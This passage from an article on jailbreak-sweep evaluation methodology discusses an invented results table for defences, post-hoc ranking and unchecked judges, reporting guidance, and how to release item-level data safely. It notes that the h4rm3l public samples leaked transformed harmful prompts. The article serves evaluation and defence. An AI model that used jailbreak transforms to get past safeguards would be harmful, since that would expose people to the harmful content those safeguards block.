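| Planned and exploratory comparisons | None planned, so all 12 are exploratory |
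| Benign results | Refusals of 2% with no defence, 3% with the normaliser (interval 1.4% to 6.4%) and 8% with the paraphraser (5.0% to 12.6%); no transformed benign requests |
| Ranking rule | Lowest rate in the worst row, chosen after seeing the results: paraphraser 15%, normaliser 26%, no defence 40% |

Filling in the table exposes the grid's weaknesses. Nobody measured the judge's errors, so the translation rows are hard to interpret, and nobody chose a ranking rule in advance. A fair summary would be that the paraphraser had the lower worst-row rate on these 200 items, in an exploratory comparison with a corrected p-value of 0.051 and an unchecked judge. The data do not support the much stronger claim that the paraphraser is the better defence.

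The list of cells should include any that the researchers ran but left out of the results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, for example, describes 12 attacks and explains that its results cover only 11 because of a limitation in the automated judge.

Official guidance covers parts of this list, but none of it is specifically about sweeps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting uncertainty, checking automated judges against human labels and choosing summaries that suit the purpose, such as worst-case figures for risk. It also recommends tuning a test on different items from those used for the final results. In a sweep, this means not adjusting the transforms on the reported items. The guidance excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results.

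NIST, the US standards institute, has been working on similar advice. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that includes a section on analysing and reporting results, and invited comments until the end of March. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, applies generalised linear mixed models, which include the logistic model with item effects described earlier, to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It concludes that mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

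### Releasing item-level data

Others can repeat most of the analysis from a file of item numbers, transform classes, defences, attempt numbers and labels. These fields are enough for paired tests, union coverage, interactions and resampling. The file can leave out the text of the requests and answers, which in a jailbreak sweep includes working attacks and harmful content. For the invented grid, the file would have 2,400 rows for the harmful requests and 600 for the benign ones.

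The report can include hashes of the requests, but if the requests come from a public benchmark, anyone can hash each benchmark item and look for a match. Including a secret key in the hash calculation prevents this.

Some researchers need access to the text because they can't check the judge or the transforms without it. MLCommons withholds its prompts, templates and code, but keeps the evidence so that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends a similar combination of anonymised logs and restricted access, with release as the default.

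Withholding the text makes results harder to interpret. In the MLCommons results, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. These models may have been robust, may have failed to understand the transformed requests, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The judge may also have made mistakes. Outside readers can't tell which explanation is right without the prompts and answers.

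The h4rm3l dataset shows how published samples can reveal questions that were meant to be withheld. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that its database stores only an identifier for each question because access to the original dataset is restricted. But the sample responses on the public page include the full transformed prompts, many of which make the harmful request obvious. They also include harmful answers and the judge's explanations, which describe the request.

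The page also illustrates the problem with combining rows. It describes 113 attacks on 50 requests, but displays a single grid of six models by 48 items. Two of the sample answers marked as successful attacks are plainly refusals, and the judge classifies them as refusals in its explanations. This is probably because each cell combines the results of many attacks, while the page displays the answer to only one.

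Searching the released files for the original requests would have missed the leaked prompts, because the transforms reword or scramble the text. It is safer to decide in advance which fields to release and leave out everything else.
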